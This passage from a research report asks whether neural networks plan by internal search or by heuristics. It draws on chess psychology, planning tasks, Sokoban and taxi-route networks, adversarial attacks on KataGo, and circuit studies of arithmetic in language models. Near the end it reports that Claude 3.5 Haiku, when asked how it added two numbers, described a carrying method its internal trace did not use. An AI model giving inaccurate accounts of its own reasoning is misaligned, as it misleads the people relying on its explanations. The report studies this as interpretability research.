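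In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied tournaments in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the normal time. Results in these games accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9. This figure measures how closely results in fast games match the differences between players' ratings, not how much of their skill comes from recognition. If calculation added 300 points to every player's strength, fast games would rank the players exactly as slow games do, and the correlation would be perfect, even though every player would be much weaker without calculation. Good recognition may also make a player better at calculating, in which case players who are better at one would tend to be better at the other.

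Burns also found that short time limits make players' results more equal, and that this effect is smaller among stronger players. Van Harreveld and colleagues, by contrast, found that differences in skill predicted the winner less well as time limits became shorter, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. They took this to mean that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. However, fast games could also be less predictable because hurried players make careless mistakes.

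The psychologist Dennis Holding had gone further and denied that pattern recognition was important, arguing that chess skill depends on search, general knowledge and evaluation. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst looked for evidence on this claim by using a chess program to find top grandmasters' blunders. They generally defined a blunder as a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The table gives the rates that Gobet reports from their 2003 study.

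| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Less than 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold (without seeing the board) | Similar to rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst considered the 36 percent increase in blunders in rapid games substantial. Gobet replied that if search were the main source of strength, cutting the time to a sixth should have caused a larger increase. But a player who depends on search could also lose only a little. Someone who considers three moves at every turn needs three times as long for each extra ply, so with a sixth of the time they would search less than two plies shallower. Gobet's stronger objection is that counting blunders misses small errors, which he argues decide more games at the top level.

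Limiting a player's time does not cleanly separate recognition from calculation, because a grandmaster can check a short line in a few seconds and extra time also lets a player recognize more patterns. *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) instead compared the first move each player proposed with the move that player chose after up to five minutes. Stronger players proposed better first moves, but in complex positions players at every level improved on their first choice. This is good evidence that deliberation contributes something, but it is less useful for measuring recognition, because the players may already have done some calculation before naming a first move.

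### Inferring planning depth from choices

It is difficult to measure how far chess players look ahead because psychologists have had trouble building models that predict individual players' moves. Simpler laboratory tasks, such as two-step choices, limit how far anyone can plan. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) chose a game of intermediate difficulty, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row.

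Their model of a player has a heuristic for judging positions and a search that uses it. The value of a position s is

V(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + noise,

where each f counts how often a certain pattern appears on the board and each w is the weight the player gives it. The search builds a tree by repeatedly extending the line that currently looks best for both sides. It also drops branches with low values. To imitate lapses of attention, the model ignores some patterns at random.

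Van Opheusden and colleagues could not observe the tree in a player's head, so they inferred it from the player's moves. They adjusted the model's weights, tree size and other parameters to maximize the probability it gave to those moves. Planning depth is the length of the best line in the fitted model's tree. Suppose a player repeatedly chooses moves that have no apparent immediate benefit but lead to a win three moves later. A model with a small tree would give those moves a low probability, whatever weights it gave the patterns, while a model with a larger tree would give them a higher one.

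The fitted model predicted about 41 percent of the moves not used to fit it, on a board with up to 36 empty squares. Versions without tree search did worse. Although the researchers fitted the model only to people's choices, its search also partly predicted how long they thought (average correlation 0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54). A model could match people's moves without choosing them the way people do, so the data on thinking time and gaze make it more likely that people were looking ahead.

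Thirty people then practiced the game in five sessions. Their planning depth grew by about one move, and their strength by 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The weights in the players' heuristics became slightly worse. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth also increased by nearly one move over 100 games. Their weights improved too, perhaps because those weights started worse than the laboratory players'.

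In the study's title, "expertise" means a few hours of practice at a game with few useful patterns. People can guess most of these patterns from the rules, so their heuristics have little room to improve. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess and Go. Gobet and a colleague made a similar point about the game's simplicity in *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study. The absolute search depths, typically four to six moves, are also less reliable than the changes in depth, because the model often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled.

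A new heuristic can look like deeper search. A player who learns to recognize an arrangement that usually wins in three moves can choose it without looking three moves ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed that they could distinguish search depth from the weights of the patterns in their model, and their result held for several alternative models. But they could not rule out that players used patterns missing from all the models. An experiment with time limits gave mixed support for real look-ahead. Planning depth increased by about 0.6 moves when the limit rose from 5 to 20 seconds, as expected, but the players did not become stronger. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which canceled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

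Stronger players were better at rebuilding the patterns that the model used for evaluation. If they recognize those patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead, so recognition would speed up search rather than replace it.

### How people adjust their look-ahead

People playing a game for the first time seem to look ahead very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play tic-tac-toe and 40 invented variants of games like it, with different boards and winning conditions. Each person played a given game only once. A model that looked one move ahead and checked whether that move helped its own line or blocked the opponent's best explained people's moves in 37 of the 41 games. It did better than a model that searched about five moves deep with a more sophisticated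 evaluation, though deeper search fit about as well late in a game, when fewer moves remained.

This complicates Wentworth's argument that human flexibility is a reason to expect general-purpose search. These players coped with new goals while comparing only the immediate results of their moves. But the heuristics in the model come directly from the rules of each game, and counting progress toward a line while ignoring the opponent's future replies resembles the relaxation that Wentworth described. The players' flexibility may therefore lie in how they produce heuristics, with little search afterward. The test was also fairly easy, since every game involved placing pieces on a grid, and the model did worse on some of the odder variants, such as those where completing a line loses.

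People plan further ahead when more is at stake. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people collected gems in problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At each level, the model that planned exactly as far as the problem required best matched their first attempts. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) found that chess players spend more time on positions where further thought is more valuable. People therefore have some way of judging when their first idea is not good enough, which a fallback search would also need.

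Beginners may rely more on pattern recognition, and elite players more on calculation. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports a study of novices in which memory for real positions was the best predictor of rating, while planning time did not predict it. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) started with Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating without tree search, and added a second network that could use Stockfish's evaluations of 16 likely moves. This reduced prediction error by about half a percent for players rated between 2500 and 2800 on Lichess, 4 percent between 2800 and 2900, 12 percent between 2900 and 3000, and 22 percent above 3000. Carlson interprets the larger reductions as evidence of calculation by elite players.

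The sharp change at 2800 is misleading, because Carlson gave the network Stockfish's evaluations for most games above that rating but only for the slower games below it. The rise from 4 to 22 percent doesn't have this problem, but it has other explanations. Maia-3 is less accurate at extreme ratings, and Stockfish's evaluations help predict good moves however a player finds them. A grandmaster who avoids a losing move may have calculated the refutation or recognized the danger at once. Undetected cheating could also add to the effect. Accounts that Lichess had labeled as bots or flagged for violations produced at least three-quarters of the original data above 3000. Carlson removed them, but Lichess may have missed some players who used a chess program.

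### Intuition outside games

Unlike games, many expert decisions have no fixed rules or clear result. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed commanders of fire crews and found that they rarely compared options. A commander recognized a situation as familiar, and one plausible action came to mind. The commander then imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed likely to work. If not, the commander changed the plan or considered another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

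The commander's decision process involves look-ahead, usually along a single line, and uses heuristics to propose the action. Whether it counts as search depends on the definition, because the commander tests a candidate against a goal but may never have two candidates to compare. Evidence only that a commander imagines a future would show that the commander looks ahead, but not that they choose among several plans. Jenner gave the same caution about Leela's network.

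In a 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, best known for his research on errors of judgment, tried to settle when expert intuition deserves trust. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain stable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions much better than predicting the price of individual shares. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel sure of their intuitions even when they have had no chance to learn reliable cues.

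Both conditions apply to heuristics in a network. Self-play in a game with fixed rules provides stable cues and an enormous amount of feedback, so we would expect it to produce good heuristics. A distribution shift breaks the connection between the cues and the outcome, but the heuristics may still give confident answers and so never trigger a fallback search.

### Where the comparison with networks fails

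The human evidence best fits the intermediate picture, in which heuristics choose a few moves for a limited search. Like a master's chunks, AlphaZero's policy network narrows the choice of moves at every step of the search. Stronger players in van Opheusden and colleagues' experiments looked further ahead, but that does not establish that stronger networks do so internally.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports a result that seems to support this. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so the same network can imitate weaker or stronger players without any change to its weights. Litman switched off each of its 128 attention heads, the components that move information between squares, and measured the effect on the score of a fork, a move that attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating input rose from 700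 to 2500, the average location of the heads that mattered shifted 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. Litman compares this to the growth of planning depth in people.

The resemblance is probably superficial. The important heads also moved deeper for blunders and for quiet moves that threatened nothing. The shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one, though it should have grown with the length of the solution if the later layers computed moves further ahead. Heuristics that build on other heuristics could also explain the shift, as with the deeper networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained.

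Human experts are a poor guide to what training produces, partly because people can think longer about a difficult position, while a single forward pass uses a fixed amount of computation. A network without tree search is therefore closer to a person who must always move quickly, and the studies of fast chess show how strong such a player can be. A language model that writes out a chain of thought is more like a person with time to think.

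The other difference is the amount of experience. Collins and colleagues note that game-playing systems have used more game data than a human expert could acquire in a lifetime. A common estimate, which Gobet and Simon repeat, is that chess expertise takes about 10,000 hours. Someone who studied a new position every 30 seconds for that long would see 1.2 million positions. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer trained on 15.3 billion evaluated moves. At about 30 moves per position, that is roughly 500 million positions, more than 400 times as many. People often meet positions for which they have no good heuristic, and calculation is then especially useful. A network with so much more practice can learn heuristics for much rarer patterns, so it has less to gain from searching within a forward pass.

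## Behavioral tests: telling search from heuristics by outputs alone

Psychologists can rarely observe planning directly, so they look for situations in which a planner and a creature of habit would behave differently. AI researchers have used the same approach with networks. A system that plans should:

- adjust at once when a goal loses its value or something blocks the usual route
- do better when it has more time to compute
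- have more trouble with problems whose solutions take more steps
- keep working in situations that were rare or absent in training.

These signatures mostly concern search in the broader senses. Outputs can suggest that a system uses information about the consequences of its actions, but they seldom show whether it compares alternatives.

### When a goal loses its value

In a classic experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then feed it that food until it no longer wants any. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing produces no food, so the rat can't learn anything new about the effect of pressing. If it presses less from the start, it seems to connect the lever with the food and the food with its present value, whereas if it presses as often as before, it is probably acting on habit. However, a heuristic that takes the food's value as an input would also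 pass this test, just as a simple rule could guide an agent to a new goal on the grid.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that allows a similar comparison on every trial (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). A participant first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to situation X 70 percent of the time and situation Y 30 percent of the time, and B has the reverse odds. In either situation, the participant then chooses between two more options, each of which has some chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so participants have to keep learning.

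Suppose someone chooses option A, unexpectedly ends up in state Y and wins a reward. Someone acting from habit, which strengthens whatever came before a reward, will favor A next time, while someone who plans will favor option B, because B usually leads to Y.

| What happened after the first choice | Simple habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat the choice | Repeat the choice |
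| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat the choice | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat the choice |

Daw and colleagues found both influences in people's choices. But Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that some strategies that involve no planning can still look like planning on this task. For example, a participant could learn the habit "when Y has been giving rewards, choose B." After a reward in Y, this habit produces the same choice as planning, without any thought about where B leads.

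One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that B starts to lead mostly to X. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that does this. After a reversal, the old habit leads to the wrong choice, while a planner who notices the change can adapt. But four rules would cover this version, one for each combination of which situation is rewarded more and which way the transitions currently run. With enough practice, a participant or a network could learn those rules too.

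A failure to plan is also hard to interpret. According to simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning does not improve performance on the original task, partly because A and B are rewarded at similar rates. Even if every option in Y were rewarded 75 percent of the time and every option in X only 25 percent, B would be rewarded 60 percent of the time and A 40 percent, and the difference is usually much smaller. Someone who can plan may therefore not bother, and training on the task would put little pressure on a network to learn to plan.

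### Taxi routes with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested how networks respond when forced off their route. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, and the network learned to predict the next turn. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks. On new pairs of starting points and destinations, 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

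The researchers then added detours by replacing a certain percentage of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on varied shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
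| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A program that searched an accurate map would score 100 percent in every row. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides would include at least one. The first network failed on 31 percent of rides, which suggests it rarely recovered from even one detour. This is good evidence that it did not find its excellent routes by searching a map.

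The network trained on random walks is a harder case because it handled most detours but often treated two routes to the same intersection as if they allowed different continuations. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained streets with physically impossible directions. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the same network's internal activity. From that activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they changed the activity to indicate a different intersection near the destination, the network usually output the correct turn for that intersection. Its mistakes came mainly from overlap between the representations of different intersections.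 Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised its success in a severe detour test from 63 to 72 percent. In the network trained on shortest routes, the same method reached 90 percent accuracy for only 13 percent of intersections, so that network's failures probably do reflect a poor map.

An accurate map does not imply search, either. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk network chooses among legal turns helped by an internal "compass" representing the destination's direction. This resembles the rule of thumb of stepping toward the goal's column, and it lets the network head for any destination without comparing routes.

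### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled room. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one move can make a level unsolvable. Programmers often use the game to test planning algorithms.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) to play it. The network is recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one game step to the next, stored as a grid that matches the layout of the level. The version that usually performed best has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It has no built-in tree search or simulator of the game, and it learned only from rewards.

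Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behavior and looked for three of them, which were generalization to new situations, learning from little data and improvement with extra thinking time. After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99 percent of new levels, while a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 56 percent. DRC trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. When the researchers limited training to 10,000 levels, DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on those it had practiced, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller DRC network.

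These results show that DRC did not simply memorize solutions. They are weaker evidence against heuristics, since a rule such as "never push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target" works in every level, however many boxes it has.

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time by making the network wait at the start of each level while it received the same picture repeatedly. It then solved about 5 percent more of a set of medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid-shaped memory, did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and found that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives the same figure for ten repetitions. The DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in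 Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also solved more medium and hard levels when given up to five extra steps.

The choice of levels may have increased the effect. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that another DRC network had failed ten times with its memory erased at every step. Memory and time are probably more useful on those levels than on ordinary ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that their network sometimes walked in a circle before an irreversible move, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. Several experiments suggest that the network was gaining time to compute:

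- Six forced waiting steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.
- When they trained networks for which waiting cost less than moving, those networks waited more, but the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

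The extra time seems to prevent greedy mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them. This is strong evidence that its computation continues over several steps and that its first answer is often unfinished. It is much weaker evidence that the network compares plans, because the grid network that spreads marks outward from the goal would also benefit from more passes.

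Taufeeque and colleagues could read a plan from the network's activity, but they reported with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. The benefit of thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions A* had to explore. They noted that the network might still be searching with a different heuristic from A*'s, or it might be using heuristics to improve a single plan.

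### Problems with longer solutions

A search with a limited budget should do worse on problems with longer solutions, and extra time should help most on those problems. DRC partly fits this pattern, since the levels it solved only with extra thinking steps tended to have longer solutions.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on simple levels with long zigzag paths, replacing its last part so that it could play on larger grids. It solved every zigzag up to 15 by 15 squares but none that were larger, however long it had to think. A search like A* would have solved those too, given enough time. The limit may come from how far the network can carry information across the grid, or from the replacement part. Either way, a network can fail on deep problems even when they require few difficult choices.

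Errors can also increase with depth because deeper problems are rarer in the training data. The taxi rides in the random-walk network's training data started 9 moves from their destinations, but in one of Vafa and colleagues' tests the median distance was 32. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network tracked its position especially poorly when it had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data and 5.4 percent of the test. A researcher who looked only at the outputs could have attributed the growing number of errors to the limits of a search.

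### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Altered tasks can show whether a network has learned one general method or many narrow ones, even when no planning is involved. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, including in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law, this force is

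F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best fit its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The researchers concluded that the network behaved as if it had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks.

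The comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network that receives only positions has little information about that mass, while the comparison model received it directly. But a network that applied Newton's law would still have made the force depend on distance, and in three of the five formulas it did not.

Predicting orbits also doesn't require a concept of force. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits before Newton explained those shapes. The result is therefore good evidence that accurate predictions can come from something less general than the underlying law, but it doesn't show how the network predicts orbits. The same study found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often produced a wrong board that still had the same legal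 next moves as the real one.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

We can check these tests on Go programs, because we know that they search. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program in 2022, combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training.

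In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacking program loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the program's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time.

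KataGo's developers began training it on such positions as a defense in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against a version from May 2024. They also tried their own defense, training KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
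|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No search | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2024, trained on examples of the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The figures for 1 million and 10 million positions come from only 50 games each. All the attacks in the table use encircled groups, though Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack. As a third defense, they trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, but it was vulnerable too. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on several other superhuman programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

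KataGo searches thousands or millions of positions, but the search relies on its network's poor estimates of which moves are worth examining and how safe the ring is. From its moves alone, we might conclude that it doesn't search, since a beginner could see some of these captures coming. Searching about 2,400 times as many positions reduced the attacker's wins only from 97 to 72 percent. Tamassia and Böhmer saw a similar problem in their altered mazes.

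The attacks are more informative about the network inside KataGo. Each defense worked well against the attacks it had trained on but failed against variations that make little difference to a human player. We would expect this if the network judges a group's safety with heuristics and training adds new ones for particular shapes. A general method for checking whether a group can escape should have handled the variations too.

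### How much each signature can show

A test result is informative to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose extra thinking time would help 90 percent of networks that search and 70 percent of recurrent networks that only refine an answer with heuristics. If we initially considered the two kinds of network equally likely, seeing a benefit would raise the probability of search from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

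Immediate adjustment to a new goal or a blocked route is the most useful of the four signatures, if the situation is unfamiliar and the system has no chance to practice. Success is evidence that a system uses information about consequences instead of repeating stored responses, but it doesn't distinguish a search that compares routes from a compass combined with an accurate map. Repeated failure after tiny detours, as with the taxi network trained on shortest routes, is strong evidence against general-purpose search over the streets.

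The other signatures, including gains from extra time and difficulty with deeper problems, only make search more or less likely. The KataGo example confirms that failure in an altered situation is weak evidence against search. Success is more informative when familiar heuristics would suggest the wrong answer, which is one reason researchers have tested Leela on composed chess problems.

Combining these tests would be better than using any one alone. Researchers could vary thinking time and solution length in the same experiment, using equally familiar problems. If a network searches, more time should let it solve longer problems, until it runs out of memory. DRC's improvement on longer levels fits this prediction, but its fixed limit on zigzags does not.

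### Block's look-up table

Even a perfect set of behavioral tests could not settle the question. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. Within that length it talks as well as a person does, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

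The same argument applies to planning. A large enough table could store a good Sokoban move for every possible history of a game. It could also imitate the benefit of thinking time by storing better moves for histories that begin with a few waiting steps. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that imitated a planning process almost perfectly should count as planning. Their behavioral definition would count it, but this report is about the process that produces the behavior.

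In practice, the networks are too small to store a complete table. In an empty room of 8 by 8 squares, there are about 24 trillion ways to arrange four boxes, four targets and a player. Storing one of four moves for each arrangement would take 48 trillion bits, and inner walls would add many more. Taufeeque and colleagues' network has 1.29 million weights, which is about 41 million bits at 32 bits per weight. A network that small can solve nearly all new levels only if it uses regularities that many positions share. But heuristics also use such regularities, and a network of this size could hold either a large collection of them or a search procedure.

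## Networks found to compute with many heuristics: arithmetic and Othello

Researchers have to look inside a network to tell whether it uses a general procedure or a large collection of heuristics. Arithmetic is a good place to start because addition has a short, exact procedure, and a network that had learned something similar would not need thousands of narrow rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use such rules anyway.

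The study covered Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The models had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Every answer was a single token, so a model had to produce it in one forward pass, without writing down any steps.

### From a whole model to 200 neurons per layer

The two main kinds of component in a transformer are attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token separately. To find the components that matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted a component as important if the replacement made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to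 answer 38.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. A probe could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

The important components form a circuit. When the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activity, the circuit kept 96 percent of the model's performance. This figure measures how close the correct answer's score came to the highest score of any token, not how often the circuit answered correctly, and it covers only problems that the full model solves.

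An MLP has thousands of neurons, and each responds to some pattern by raising or lowering the scores of certain tokens. Patching the neurons individually showed that very few had a large effect. Keeping only the top 200 in each of the later layers, about 1.5 percent, was enough for the circuit to work. The important neurons differed between operations, so the researchers analyzed 3,200 neurons for each operation.

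### How small pushes add up to 158

Many of these neurons had recognizable activation patterns. One in layer 24 was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a remainder (the first number is even), a digit pattern (the result has a 5 in the tens place) or two equal numbers. Some responded to only one of the two numbers and passed information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

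An invented example shows how heuristics can combine. Suppose that for "226 − 68 =" one rule raises the score of every number from 150 to 180, another does so for every number with a 5 in the tens place, and a third for every number ending in 8. Of the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 fits all three rules, though 20 others fit two. A model makes each answer's probability proportional to e raised to its score. If every rule adds 1 to the scores, 158 is the most likely answer, but its probability is only about 1 percent. If every rule adds 5, its probability is 87 percent. A model can therefore be confident in an answer that no single rule identifies, as long as enough neurons raise that answer's score.

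Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the top neurons to at least one rule. For each rule, they compared the problems it should cover with an equal number of problems on which the neuron had the most effect. An overlap of 60 percent counted as a match. This test is lenient for broad rules, because a neuron that responds at random would have an overlap of about 50 percent with a rule that covers half of all problems.

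The ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons matched to one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and had less effect on other problems. The researchers also used the rules to predict which neurons the model would need for a particular problem. Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons matched to other rules.

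In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less. The errors therefore did not seem to come from a shortage of rules. Some neurons fail to respond to problems that their rule should cover, so even a large collection can raise the correct answer's score too little.

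### Larger models and earlier stages of training

Llama3-70B used the same kind of mechanism, and the ablations affected it more than they affected Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It solved 99 percent of both the subtractions and the multiplications, while Llama3-8B solved 96 percent of the subtractions and 84 percent of the multiplications, so high accuracy did not require an obvious change of method.

Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000 to see whether heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, neurons that kept the same role until the end provided on average 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to near zero at every stage, which suggests that heuristics were the main mechanism throughout this period.

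That leaves the first 23,000 steps, when the model was still poor at arithmetic. Even the finished Pythia-6.9B got only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right, so it is a weak guide to what a more capable model would learn with further training.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the heuristics depend on how a problem is written. In Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, they found a core set of neurons used for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. These neurons help produce the answer, so the copied activity may simply have carried the answer over. Still, the shared core is evidence that the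 heuristics depend on the numbers rather than the phrasing.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same kind of computation very differently. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The models' internal activity for a number a was close to a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

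Each T gives a circle on which numbers repeat every T steps. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form a kind of helix. On the circle for T = 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle for T = 100, the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. That circle would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but its neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. The circles with smaller T make the last digit much easier to distinguish.

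Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from work on small networks that learn modular addition after grokking. In GPT-J, they replaced the activity for the first number with the values their formula predicted. This recovered about 86 percent of the effect of restoring the original activity. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and the evidence for a helix representing the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B. The helix also described GPT-J's activity less well when the task was to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5.

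The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers, and a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 could be part of a wave with a longer period. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with both descriptions. About 74 percent of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against a failure to carry as the cause. The rule for the last digit supports numbers 10 above and below the correct answer as strongly as the correct answer itself, so a weak estimate of the size is enough to cause the error.

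### An estimate and a last digit

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labor in 2025 when they traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network produced a rough estimate of about 92. Another used a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the trace.

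The model also used the memorized fact outside arithmetic problems. The fact was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, because 1959 + 36 is 1995. Replacing it with the fact for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports features for the last digit and the tens digit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as well.

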